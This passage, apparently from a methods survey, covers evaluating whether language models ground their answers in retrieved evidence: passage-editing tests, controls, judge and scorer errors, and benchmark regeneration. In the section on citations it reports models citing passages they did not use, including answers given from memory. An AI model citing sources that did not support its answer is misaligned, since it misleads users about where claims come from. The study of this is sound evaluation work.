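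Deswal kept one output per item, generated at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word. This removes most of the randomness in the reply to a given prompt, but we can't tell from one output how close the model was to giving a different reply, or whether a small change in the prompt's wording would have led to one.

The rule that every conflict must be flagged also affects the score more here than it would in a test that averaged its conditions, because a model that resolves a conflict sensibly and explains its choice loses credit for the whole quartet. A fairer version could include some conflicts that can be resolved from the passages, with the resolved answer as the expected reply, and require a flag only when the passages give no reason to prefer one over the other.

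## What a changed or unchanged answer shows: CUE-R

Deswal changed the whole set of passages between conditions, so EviScope can't show what any single passage contributed. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, edited one retrieved passage at a time and compared the model's replies before and after. They used three edits:

- *Remove* deletes the passage.
- *Replace* puts in a passage on a related topic that does not support the answer.
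- *Duplicate* adds a second copy of the passage.

Unlike the replacements in NQ-Swap, the new passage offers no new answer for the model to follow.

The questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar multi-step set. A keyword search retrieved five passages for each question. The model then returned an answer, its confidence from 0 to 1, and a list of the passages it had relied on. Jain and Vedam chose one passage to edit, preferring one that was both on the model's list and marked as supporting in the dataset. They ran both models at temperature zero. The table shows the share of correct answers.

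| Model and questions | Original | Remove | Replace | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 200 from HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, 100 from 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, 100 from HotpotQA | 69% | 48% | 49% | 67% |

"Correct" here means matching the dataset's answer, so an abstention counts as an error even when the evidence is gone and abstaining is right. The confidence figures suggest that many of the errors were not abstentions. After a removal on HotpotQA, Qwen's stated confidence differed from its correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) by 0.639 on average. Right answers, 28.5% of the total, can account for at most 0.285 of that, so the wrong replies had an average confidence of at least (0.639 − 0.285) / 0.715, or about 0.5. In the one abstention that Jain and Vedam describe in detail, the model gave a confidence of zero. If that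 was typical, Qwen often gave a wrong answer with some confidence.

Jain and Vedam also measured how far each edit changed the model's overall behaviour. Their score gives a weight of 0.5 to changes in the list of passages, 0.3 to a changed answer and 0.2 to the change in confidence. It averaged 0.632 after a removal and 0.074 after a duplication. But much of the removal score comes from the test's design, because a model can't list a passage that is no longer there. If the model had listed only that passage, the removal alone would add 0.5 to the score, so changes in the answer are a better guide to an edit's effect.

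### Seven explanations and their controls

Qwen answered 117 of the 200 HotpotQA questions correctly before the removals and 57 afterwards. Changed and unchanged answers each have several possible causes, so neither is enough to establish whether the passage mattered for a given question.

| After the edit | Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | The model remembered it | Ask for a closed-book answer |
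| Same answer | Another passage supports it | Remove all the supporting passages together |
| Same answer | The edit left a clue | Check the question, titles and remaining text for leaks |
| Same answer | The model guessed | Repeat the run and compare the score with chance |
| Different answer | The model used the target claim | Change the claim to support a specific new answer |
| Different answer | The edit disturbed the input in some other way | Make an edit that preserves the meaning |
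| Different answer | Replies vary from run to run | Repeat the run with identical input |

### When the answer stays the same

Jain and Vedam also ran Qwen on 200 HotpotQA questions with no passages, and it answered 44 correctly. If these were the same questions as in the removal test, at least 13 of the 57 that Qwen answered correctly after removal were ones it got wrong with no passages. The control also favored memory, because its prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge, while the removal prompt told it to use only the context. They did not run this control on GPT-5.2, so that model's 48% score after removal could come from a good memory or from good use of the four remaining passages.

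A correct closed-book answer shows only that the model *could* have answered from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by replacing a number, often a year, throughout the retrieved passages. For 220 of its claims, Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without any passages, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of these cases. It also kept the original value for 6 of the 205 claims where it had failed to produce that value closed-book. The closed-book control should therefore change our estimate of how likely an answer is to have come from memory, but it can't show whether any particular answer did.

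The same experiment shows why a leakage check matters. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. They noticed the problem when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason. In 31% to 95% of the cases first labelled as memory, the original value was still visible in a title or the question. Editing the titles and dropping questions that contained the original value roughly halved the measured rate of memory answers.

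Other documents can leak the answer too. Huq and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check that none of their distracting documents contained the invented answer.

Guessing is mainly a concern when there are few possible answers. One HotpotQA question asks whether two film directors had the same nationality, and a coin toss would get it right half the time. A model that is guessing may change its answer when the tester repeats the run, but at temperature zero it will tend to repeat its guess.

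*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often each explanation applies. The researchers masked the part of a document that stated a fact and examined 30 correct answers that two models still gave. They had chosen facts with no known second source in the text, and the models had failed to answer these questions without the document.

| Why the answer survived | Answers |
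|---|---|
| The fact appeared elsewhere in the pages, in text or a picture | 17 |
| The model could count or infer it from what remained | 5 |
| The model recalled the public source | 5 |
| The model guessed among a few options | 3 |

The masking had not removed the evidence in 22 of the 30 cases. The questions in the five cases of recall had passed a closed-book check, so the rest of the document may have helped the model remember an answer it could not produce from the question alone.

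### Two documents that give the same answer

Suppose a model receives two documents with the question "When did the Ostby ferry stop running?" A newspaper article and a company history both say 1974. The tester tries all four combinations:

| Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|
| Article and company history | 1974 |
| Company history only | 1974 |
| Article only | 1974 |
| Neither | The evidence does not give the year |

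The last row shows that the reply depended on having at least one of the two documents. A tester who made only single removals would wrongly conclude that the model used neither, because removing either document alone changes nothing.

The result would be different for a question that needs both documents. If the article gives the date of the last ferry and the company history gives the date a bridge opened, a model needs both to tell whether the ferry was still running when the bridge opened. Removing either document should then change the reply.

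Even together, the four rows don't show which document the model used when it had both. It could have used the article, the company history or both. It could also have remembered 1974, as with the town hall's architect, and only checked it against a document. Changing the year to 1981 in both documents would test this. Changing it in only one would create a conflict, and the model might then prefer a document it hadn't used when the two agreed.

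Jain and Vedam tried removing two supporting passages, separately and together, on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two. They measured F1, which scores the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer from 0 to 1. Removing one passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

These averages could arise even if the passages were never interchangeable, although they seem to suggest that they often were. If half the questions depended entirely on the first passage and half entirely on the second, each single removal would lower the average score by 0.5 and the joint removal would lower it by 1, even though no question had a spare source. It is better to compare the joint removal with the more harmful single removal for the same question. On average, removing both passages lowered the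 score by only 0.046 more than that single removal did.

The pattern from the ferry example appeared in 7 of the 51 questions (13.7%). Jain and Vedam describe these passages as complementary and jointly necessary, but if both had been necessary, removing either one would have changed the answer. Their example suggests the passages were redundant, since the model identified the right series of books with either of two articles and named the wrong series only when both were missing.

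Redundancy is more common in long documents. Yuan and colleagues checked 154 questions about long PDF files and found that for 30 of them (19.5%), the document also stated a required fact in full outside the place marked in the dataset. This is probably an underestimate, since human reviewers found further copies for 2 of 15 questions labelled as having none. The share was about half in financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements.

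They then gave four models six pages that included such a copy. When they masked only the marked place, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they masked every known copy, 20% to 53% did. Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers to test, but the difference was large for all four.

Finding every copy is difficult. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) points out that datasets usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim rather than all the evidence. It therefore has three models look for supporting sentences and keeps those that a majority selects.

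Searching for the answer's key words or numbers is simpler but crude. Yuan and colleagues found that masking every block with a match removed the answer effectively, but only 27% of the additional blocks it masked were real copies. It also masked three times as much area as a method in which a model checked each match. Removing that much unrelated text makes it harder to say why an answer changed.

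### When the answer changes

Removing a passage takes away a fact, but it also shortens the input and moves the other passages closer together. The other two edits in *CUE-R* partly control for this. Replacing the passage kept the number of passages at five and did about as much harm as removing it. Duplicating it lengthened the input but left Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA unchanged. Input length is therefore unlikely to explain the 30-point drop.

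However, Jain and Vedam did not include a paraphrase, so we don't know how often a harmless rewrite of the same passage would have changed the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested a fuller set of edits on questions about scientific papers. They paraphrased the document, inserted irrelevant text of matched length, deleted the evidence, or changed the fact that determined the answer. They also checked that the document with the changed fact no longer supported the old answer.

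Before any further training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 49.0% of the questions correctly from the original documents and 48.7% from the paraphrases, so paraphrasing barely lowered its accuracy on average. When Xu and colleagues changed the fact, it gave the new answer to 44.5% of the questions. It correctly abstained only 22.0% of the time when they deleted the evidence.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In a smaller test with 60 questions, Jain and Vedam placed the duplicate passage directly after the original. Accuracy was 58.3% both before and after, but correctness changed on four questions (6.7%), so two answers must have become correct and two incorrect. Evaluators should therefore compare the replies question by question.

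Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the edit. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs again, the correctness of its answer changed on 3% of the control questions. They could not set the temperature for that model, but setting it to zero does not remove all variation. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tested tool use rather than grounding, found that 0.7% to 2.7% of outcomes changed across repeated runs at temperature zero, depending on the model. The scorer can vary as well. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two judge models reversed 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts at temperature zero.

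Random variation of this size can't explain a 30-point drop in accuracy, partly because it should produce improvements as well as losses. But it could explain a changed answer to any single question, and Jain and Vedam report no repeated runs of the edited inputs.

Repeating the original input is also a weaker control than paraphrasing it. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared the effects of targeted prompt changes with both controls. Of 14 effects that stood out from the variation between repeated samples, 12 did not stand out from the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain some of the gap. But a tester who only repeats the original input could still mistake sensitivity to wording for use of the evidence.

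The best evidence that the model used the target claim comes from changing the claim to support a specific new answer. If both ferry documents now give the year as 1981 and the reply changes from 1974 to 1981, disturbance or chance would have had to produce exactly that year. Deleting the claim doesn't predict a specific new answer. As Abbas and colleagues explain, a deletion removes support from every possible answer at once, while a replacement makes the model choose between two values.

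### What the controls leave open

If a model passes all these controls on the ferry question, we can be fairly confident that its reply depended on the year in the documents. That year may still be wrong, because edited passages are usually false by design, and a model that repeats the falsehood gets full credit. Qwen2.5 14B sometimes gave a more useful reply. In 140 of the replies collected by Abbas and colleagues, about a quarter of the total, it gave both the passage's value and the value it had learned in training, and objected to the source. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this.

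The controls also do not show that the model cited the passage it used. In the same study, the four largest models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the answers they gave from memory, even though no passage still contained the value.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked at citations directly by repeating the phrase-planting test of Wallat and colleagues on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article was still there, so a tester who looked only at answers would have missed the change. The citation switched in this way for 14% of 371 claims on Natural Questions.

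Their study also shows why a citation test needs an unedited baseline. In one variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage again in 79% to 90% of cases, which was below the rate in the original replies, 100% by definition. Without that comparison, the result would look like a serious fault.

Results for one question or edit may not hold for others. Removing a passage lowered Qwen3's score by 30 points on HotpotQA but only 15 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Jain and Vedam also preferred to edit passages the model's output identified as used, so their figures don't describe the effect of removing a random search result. Some questions don't suit this kind of test. Abbas and colleagues needed a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and they found one in only 132 of 800 replies on a set of questions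 with long explanatory answers.

The size of the edit also affects whether the answer changes. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5 7B kept the original value in 4.6% of the cases they could classify, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. A model may therefore use an edited date of 1981 for the last ferry but not one of 1834, so a test with only one of these dates would only partly show how far the model relies on the documents.

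## Checking the edits and the scoring: the Eval-Pair Matrix study

All these controls assume that the edit did what the tester intended and that the scorer read the reply correctly. Either assumption can fail unnoticed, as when Abbas and colleagues left the original year in the titles of their passages. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, describe both the editing and the scoring in unusual detail. They mainly wanted to know whether language models are too lenient when they grade their own answers. They needed answers with a known error, so they planted a false claim in the evidence and had models answer from it.

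### One record from start to finish

Selvam and Ghosh drew 300 questions from GaRAGe, a public dataset with human-written answers and notes on which passages support them. One question is how Caitlin Clark's debut influenced 2024 attendance in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league.

A language model first chose the target claim. This had to be a single value that appeared in both the human answer and the passages, and a faithful answer would have to change if the value changed in the passages. Here the model picked the 48% rise in attendance and changed it to 35%. It then either rewrote each passage or gave a reason for leaving it unchanged. Eleven passages helped to answer the question, and the model rewrote three.

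Most records needed this kind of search. The model rewrote more than one passage in 192 of the 300 records, and as many as 14 in one of them. If it had edited only one passage in those records, the original claim would have remained in another.

Some edits also require changes to the text around the target claim. One record described a trial in which the jury found for the defence and the companies' share prices rose. When the model reversed the verdict, it also had to change the win to a loss and the rise in share prices to a fall.

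A language model then applied five checks to each edit, with string searches to help find leaks. The last column gives invented examples of how the attendance edit could have failed.

| Check | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The new value is of the same kind and fits the sentence | A city replaces the percentage |
| Effect on the answer | A faithful answer would change | The question asks which team Clark joined |
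| Consistency | Every rewritten passage supports the new claim and none supports the old one | One passage says that attendance rose by almost half |
| No leakage | The old value and any distinctive clues to it are gone | A headline still gives 48% |
| Real contradiction | The original passages support the old claim and contradict the new one | The 35% refers to television audiences, so both figures could be true |

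One rejected edit was for a question about the benefits and risks of the cryptocurrency Ethereum 2.0 for long-term investors. The model had changed the number of past upgrades that affected the price from two to seventeen. The edit failed the checks on type, leakage and effect on the answer. The last failure is the easiest to understand, since a good answer about benefits and risks need not mention that number.

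### What the automatic checks miss

Of the 300 records, 275 passed all five checks. Selvam and Ghosh assembled the records from edits proposed by three models, so this pass rate is not the success rate of a single attempt.

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, give a better idea of how many edits a simple pipeline loses. They started with 1,246 HotpotQA questions whose short answer appeared in the supporting paragraphs but not in the distracting ones. A model proposed a replacement for each answer, and a program rejected edits that left the old answer, or in many cases just the surname, in the text, leaving 942 questions. The same model then had to answer correctly from both the original and the edited paragraphs, which left 683 questions, or 55% of the original set. On MuSiQue, 43% survived.

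The final step is risky if the tester wants to measure follow rates. The checking model may fail to give the replacement answer because the edit is bad, or because it answered from memory despite a good edit. Removing the edits in both cases leaves a set that are easy for models to follow. A person can separate the two cases by marking the answer in the passage.

Automatic checks can also pass an edit that still reveals the old answer. Li and colleagues warn that this answer may survive as a translation, part of a name or an unchanged fact. The attendance record passed all five checks but seems to contain such a fact. Its edited passage still gives the total attendance for 2024 as 2,353,735, so a model that remembers the 2023 total can work out that the rise was 48%.

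Of Selvam and Ghosh's 25 failed edits, 18 swapped names or numbers. All 46 edits that changed a cause passed. This may not mean that the causal edits were cleaner, because a string search can find a leftover number but is unlikely to detect a leftover explanation.

### Why half the answers did not follow the edit

GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash used the edited passages to answer the questions, with instructions to use only those passages and to refuse if the evidence was insufficient or inconsistent. GPT-5.4 then labeled each answer with one of six labels after comparing it with the record of the edit.

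| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the new claim | 51.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% | 48.7% |
| Gave the original claim | 3.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Gave both | 6.7% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Reported inconsistent evidence | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Refused or called the evidence insufficient | 5.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Off-target or unusable | 32.4% | 16.4% | 25.4% | 24.7% |

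Of the 460 answers that did not simply follow the edit, 366 (80%) were refusals or off-target, and only 22 (5%) were memory answers. The follow rate of 49% therefore does not mean that the models ignored the passages half the time. The memorization ratio, which counts only memory and replacement answers, is also about 5%. Models with similar follow rates can also differ in how often they refuse. The follow rates of GPT-5.4 and Grok differ by only four points, but Grok refused almost five times as often.

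Many of the answers labeled off-target were probably reasonable ones that did not mention the target claim. Selvam and Ghosh explain that GPT-5.4 often gave an answer that avoided the edited text. Three judge models later checked the off-target answers against the original passages and marked an error in only 4% of their verdicts.

For example, one question asks how recent changes at the SEC, the American securities regulator, have affected the way companies report leases. The edit replaced a phrase about the SEC's enforcement work. GPT-5.4 wrote about an accounting standard for leases and never mentioned the phrase. If a reasonable answer can leave out the target claim, the edit should fail the check for whether it affects the answer. A test with long, open-ended answers will therefore understate how often models follow the evidence unless it counts these cases separately.

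Some refusals have a similar cause. Another question asks how the cultural heritage of the sprinter Letsile Tebogo influenced his career, and the edit changed his country from Botswana to Ghana. One model refused because the passages did not explain this influence. A judge that read the original passages found no explanation either, so the refusal would have been right without the edit. The study gave the models only the edited passages, so we can't tell how many other refusals would also have been right without the edit. Running the models on the original passages too would have identified them.

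### Why the judges disagreed with the labels

The same three models also judged the answers. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the original passages, but not the edit, and had to flag any factual error. An answer that gave the rise in attendance as 35% was therefore wrong by this standard, even though it followed the edited passages given to the model that wrote it.

*Recall* is the share of answers with the planted error that a judge flagged. The table gives it for the 275 valid records.

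| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The judges missed about one planted error in six. They caught 67% of errors in answers that gave both the old and the new claim, compared with 85% in answers that gave only the new claim. Selvam and Ghosh found no clear sign that models were lenient toward their own answers. On the same answer, the model that wrote it caught errors 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges did, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more.

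In 209 verdicts, a judge flagged an answer that, according to the labels, had avoided the planted error. Such a flag can still be correct, because the judges were looking for any error, while the label records only whether the answer adopted the planted one. In the lease example, GPT-5.4 avoided the planted claim but attributed the accounting standard to the SEC. The original passages credit it to a different body, so Grok was right to flag the answer.

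One person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different real error, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. None was a genuine false alarm. The sample was not random, because the reviewer deliberately covered several kinds of behaviour. Ten of the 25 were off-target answers, which produced only about an eighth of the apparent false alarms in the valid records. Even if a random sample of 25 had contained no genuine false alarms, up to about 12% of all the apparent ones could still be genuine.

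Whether some of these flags are correct depends on which passages the judge reads. One edit changed the claim that National Dog Month promotes adoption to a claim that it discourages adoption. A model replied that the passages disagreed on this. If the edit had missed a passage, the reply accurately described the evidence the model was given. It would still be an error relative to the original passages if they contain no such disagreement. Of the 51 verdicts on replies that reported a conflict without adopting the planted claim, 46 flagged an error. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that some such flags would count as artifacts under a narrower standard.

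For an evidence-editing test, the judge therefore needs the *edited* passages. A judge given the original passages can check whether an answer agrees with them, but it will penalize a model for correctly reporting a conflict or gap that the edit created.

The labels need checking too, because they came from a single model that had also written a third of the answers. The reviewer read nine cases where a judge had apparently missed the planted error, and found that three of the answers had not adopted it. If a third of all the apparent misses were mislabeled in this way, overall recall would rise from 83% to about 88%, but nine cases are too few for a precise correction.

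### Human checks on 1,000 edits

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people check a much larger sample of edits, with 200 from each of three general question sets and 200 each from English and Chinese medical exams. Two annotators judged each edit independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Criterion | Edits that passed |
|---|---|
| The passage supports the replacement answer | 94.6% |
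| It keeps the relation that the question asks about | 94.1% |
| It reads fluently | 94.7% |
| It does not leak the original answer | 97.1% |
| All four | 88.1% |

Of the 119 edits that failed at least one criterion, only 29 failed for leakage, the easiest criterion to check by program. A tester who only searched for the old answer would have kept at least 90 bad edits. The share of edits that passed every criterion ranged from 91.5% on TriviaQA to 86.0% on HotpotQA, where the most common fault was a changed relation. For example, the question might ask where someone was born, while the edited passage says where she lived.

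Zhou and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 between annotators, which gives some idea of how reliable these figures are. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two annotators each passed 88% of the edits at random, they would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of them. A kappa of 0.77 would then correspond to agreement on about 95% of the edits.

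Agreement between annotators depends on what they have to decide. In a test for models that interpret images, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on whether an edit was valid in 86.7% of cases. In Deswal's study, the two annotators agreed on 99.4% of labels for the kind of reply the evidence called for, but on only 74.4% of secondary notes about whether the answer and citation were valid. They disagreed on the notes mainly because they interpreted the options differently for conflicting passages, so Deswal left the notes out of the main labels.

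### How bad edits change the score

Suppose that 12% of a test's edits are invalid, about the share that Zhou and colleagues found. A model follows 95% of the valid edits and gives the expected replacement for half of the invalid ones. Its measured follow rate is

0.88 × 95% + 0.12 × 50% = 89.6%.

The score is about five points too low. Bad edits cause more than half of the model's failures (6.0 of 10.4 percentage points), so a developer studying the failures would mostly be studying mistakes in the test. Even a model that followed every valid edit could score only 94% if it did no better on the bad ones.

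This becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because they make fewer real errors while the bad items remain. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gives an extreme example from another field. Experts audited 152 cases from physics tests built on public sources and attributed 148 to faults in the test or its grader and 4 to the model.

Bad edits can also change the ranking of models. If a second model also follows 95% of the valid edits but objects to most of the invalid ones, following only 20%, it scores 86.0%. It would look worse than the first model because it read the passages more critically. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, also warns that flawed questions can favour some families of models over others. Correcting that test raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on average.

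A comparison between two prompts for the same model is less sensitive to invalid edits, because both prompts are tested on the same ones. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the invalid edits from their audited sample, the average difference between two instructions rose only from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

The better remedy is to treat invalid edits as missing data rather than failures, as *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps* does. Annotators should judge the edits before they see any replies. If a tester rechecks only the items a model failed and drops those with invalid edits, the score can only rise, and the model that gets the most rechecking gains the most. Selvam and Ghosh avoided this by finalizing their list of records before any model answered.

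A valid edit can also fail to reach the model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a case where one program changed the style of the answer labels, but the scoring program built its prompts with separate code that ignored the change. In an evidence-editing test, a fault like this would make a model seem to answer from memory after every replacement and seem perfectly stable under every paraphrase. The tester can catch it by saving the exact text sent to the model before and after the edit and comparing the two.

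### Errors in the scorer

Zhou and colleagues also checked their string matching, which labeled each reply as the original answer, the replacement answer or neither. People read 450 replies, 150 from each group, and their labels matched the automatic ones on 94.2%. Of the 26 disagreements, 12 involved other names or formats for the same answer, 7 hedged replies, 5 replies with several names, and 2 explanations.

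The 94.2% agreement comes from a sample with equal numbers from each group, so it is not the program's accuracy on the full test. Agreement was 97% for original answers, 95% for replacement answers and 90% for the rest. How much the errors affect the results depends on how common each group is. Suppose the program sorts 1,000 replies into 300 original answers, 300 replacement answers and 400 that are neither. At the audit's error rates, the true numbers would be about 320 original and 302 replacement answers. The errors in the follow rate almost cancel, but the program undercounts original answers by about 20.

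Zhou and colleagues asked for short answers, which suit string matching. String matching would do worse on the longer answers that Selvam and Ghosh collected. In one of their records, the edit changed "reversible" to "irreversible" in an account of a physics paradox. A model gave the original claim in a sentence that used both words, so a search for either word would have found a match.

A judge model can handle such sentences, but its errors bias the score as well. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between the true rate and the measured one. Applied to a follow rate, it is

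measured rate = true rate × *s* + (1 − true rate) × *f*,

where *s* is the share of real replacement answers that the judge recognizes and *f* is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as replacements. If the true follow rate is 80%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 5%, the measured rate is 73%. A tester who has estimated *s* and *f* from replies labelled by people can solve the equation for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

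true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.73 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.80.

Estimates of *s* and *f* from one model may not hold for another, because a judge may find one model's replies easier to read. If a second model also has a true follow rate of 80% but writes short, plain answers, the judge might recognize 98% of its replacement answers, giving a measured rate of 79.4%. The two models would then appear to differ by more than six points, and applying the same correction to both would widen the gap.

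Fiedler found large differences of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The value of *s* − *f* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 on answers from Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. In one subject, a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. People therefore need to label a sample of replies from each model in the comparison.

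## Producing new versions of a test: MemoReason, LastingBench and WikiRecentChanges

Zhou and colleagues had people check 1,000 edits by hand, and that work loses much of its value once developers train on the published set. Testers can keep part of the set secret or produce a new version. To be practical, a new version must take much less work than the first, and it must be equally hard for the scores to be comparable. MemoReason produces new versions by putting invented names and numbers into real articles. LastingBench, in which Fang and colleagues measured closed-book scores, rewrites the passages that answer the questions in existing tests. WikiRecentChanges collects facts that have recently changed.

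### Turning an article into a template

*MemoReason*, published in September 2026, starts from 100 texts on well-known subjects such as the Apollo program. Most are the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, and a few are news reports. Each text becomes a template, with a slot for every name, date and number that can change. Each slot has one of 14 types, including person, place, award and legal instrument. A slot can have linked attributes, so that a country's name changes together with the word for its people.

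Each template has rules that the replacements must satisfy. One sentence, for example, reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died. The rule is

total casualties = injured + dead.

If a program drew the three numbers separately, it might write that there were 16 casualties, including 12 injured and 7 dead. Either 16 or 19 could then be a defensible answer to a question about the total. Under the rule, if the program draws 12 injured and 7 dead, the total must be 19.

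Some draws that follow the rule are still unusable. Suppose the question is how many more people were injured than died, and the original answer is 4. A draw of 11 injured and 7 dead would leave the answer at 4, so an answer from memory would count as correct. A tester who wants the answer to change also has to exclude such draws.

Other rules keep a group of players at two or more, or a year within the century that the text mentions. The program also preserves the order of dates and draws numbers from a range around the real ones, which prevents implausible values such as a lifespan of 800 years. A solver then fills the slots with numbers that satisfy all the equations and inequalities together.

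Claude Opus 4.6 proposes 15 candidate names per slot. The names must be pronounceable, and the researchers search Wikipedia and the web to check that they don't already exist. Annotators also soften phrases that would identify the subject even under a new name, such as "the greatest sprinter".

Each text has 12 questions, which combine four kinds of task with three kinds of answer. The tasks are finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about dates, and other inferences. The answer either changes with the replacements, stays the same, or is missing from the text. Ten variants of each text turn the 1,200 original questions into 12,000 new ones.

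Claude drafted the slots, rules and questions, but people had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs. Fifteen annotators spent about 200 hours on the templates, or two hours per text and ten minutes per question. A later audit still found 15 faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time. Most of this work only has to be done once, because the same templates can produce further variants automatically.

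### Lower scores, but few memory answers

All nine models in the study did worse on reasoning questions with changed answers, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and all the drops were statistically significant. The 15.7-point drop in the paper's abstract is for one model on one kind of reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Reasoning, answer changes | Finding a stated fact, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays the same |
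|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −8.0 | −7.8 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.6 | −5.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | −1.9 | +1.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −8.1 | −9.3 | −3.2 |

Much of the loss seems to have little to do with reasoning. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on the reasoning questions and by 5.5 on questions that only required finding a stated fact.

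The models also rarely gave the original answer. In one example, the question is how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor and the formation of its Sovereign Pact Stability Council. The passage dates these events to 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11. The text appears to be based on the article about France, which was liberated in 1944 and founded its Fifth Republic in 1958, so an answer from memory would be 14. OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9.

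*MemoReason* reports that memory answers made up 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions, depending on the model. The true share may be higher, because the calculation appears to average over all questions and count those with no failures as zero. Claude's rate of 2.0% over 300 questions would then be equivalent to six questions on which every failure was a memory answer. With ten variants of each question, that is at most 60 of Claude's 325 failures, or just under a fifth. The same calculation gives a smaller maximum share for each of the other eight models, so the conclusion that memory answers were uncommon still holds.

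Unfamiliar names might have removed the cue that triggers a memory, so the researchers kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, which is closer to an ordinary evidence-editing test. The rate of memory answers was still only 2.0% to 3.2% across four models.

It is less clear why the models failed. *MemoReason* attributes the drop to lost familiarity, but documents whose names were more common in OLMo's training data did not show a larger drop. Faulty variants could also produce lower scores with few answers from memory. If a template lacks a rule, the text can contradict the answer key, mainly on questions whose answers change. Claude's error rate on the reasoning questions rose from about 3% to 11%. If 2% of the variants had a wrong answer key, that would explain about a quarter of the rise.

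### Why the same questions matter

Models also scored lower on invented material in an earlier test, CofCa (2024), but that test used different passages and questions for the real and invented facts. If the invented set had more questions that required three steps instead of two, even a model with no memory of the facts would score lower on it. *MemoReason* argues that such differences could explain the whole gap.

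The objection concerns CofCa's design and doesn't show that the two sets differed in difficulty. Pairing each question with its own variants avoids comparing different questions, but other differences can remain. For example, an invented name may be harder to read or copy than a familiar one.

### Rewriting the passage that gives the answer

Building a template takes two hours of human work, whereas LastingBench repairs existing tests automatically. Fang and colleagues applied it to HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and a set of questions about single long documents. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to find leaked questions. A question counts as leaked if R1 does any of the following:

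- answers it correctly without the documents;
- gets a paraphrase of the question wrong, with the documents;
- gives the original answer to a version of the question that contradicts the original.

By this standard, 71% of the HotpotQA questions and 61% of the MuSiQue questions had leaked. Some of these probably had not, because the method's pseudocode does not require R1 to answer the original question correctly, so a question that is too hard in either wording also counts as leaked. Paraphrasing can also change scores for reasons other than leakage. Phi-4 scored 17 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA when the questions were reworded.

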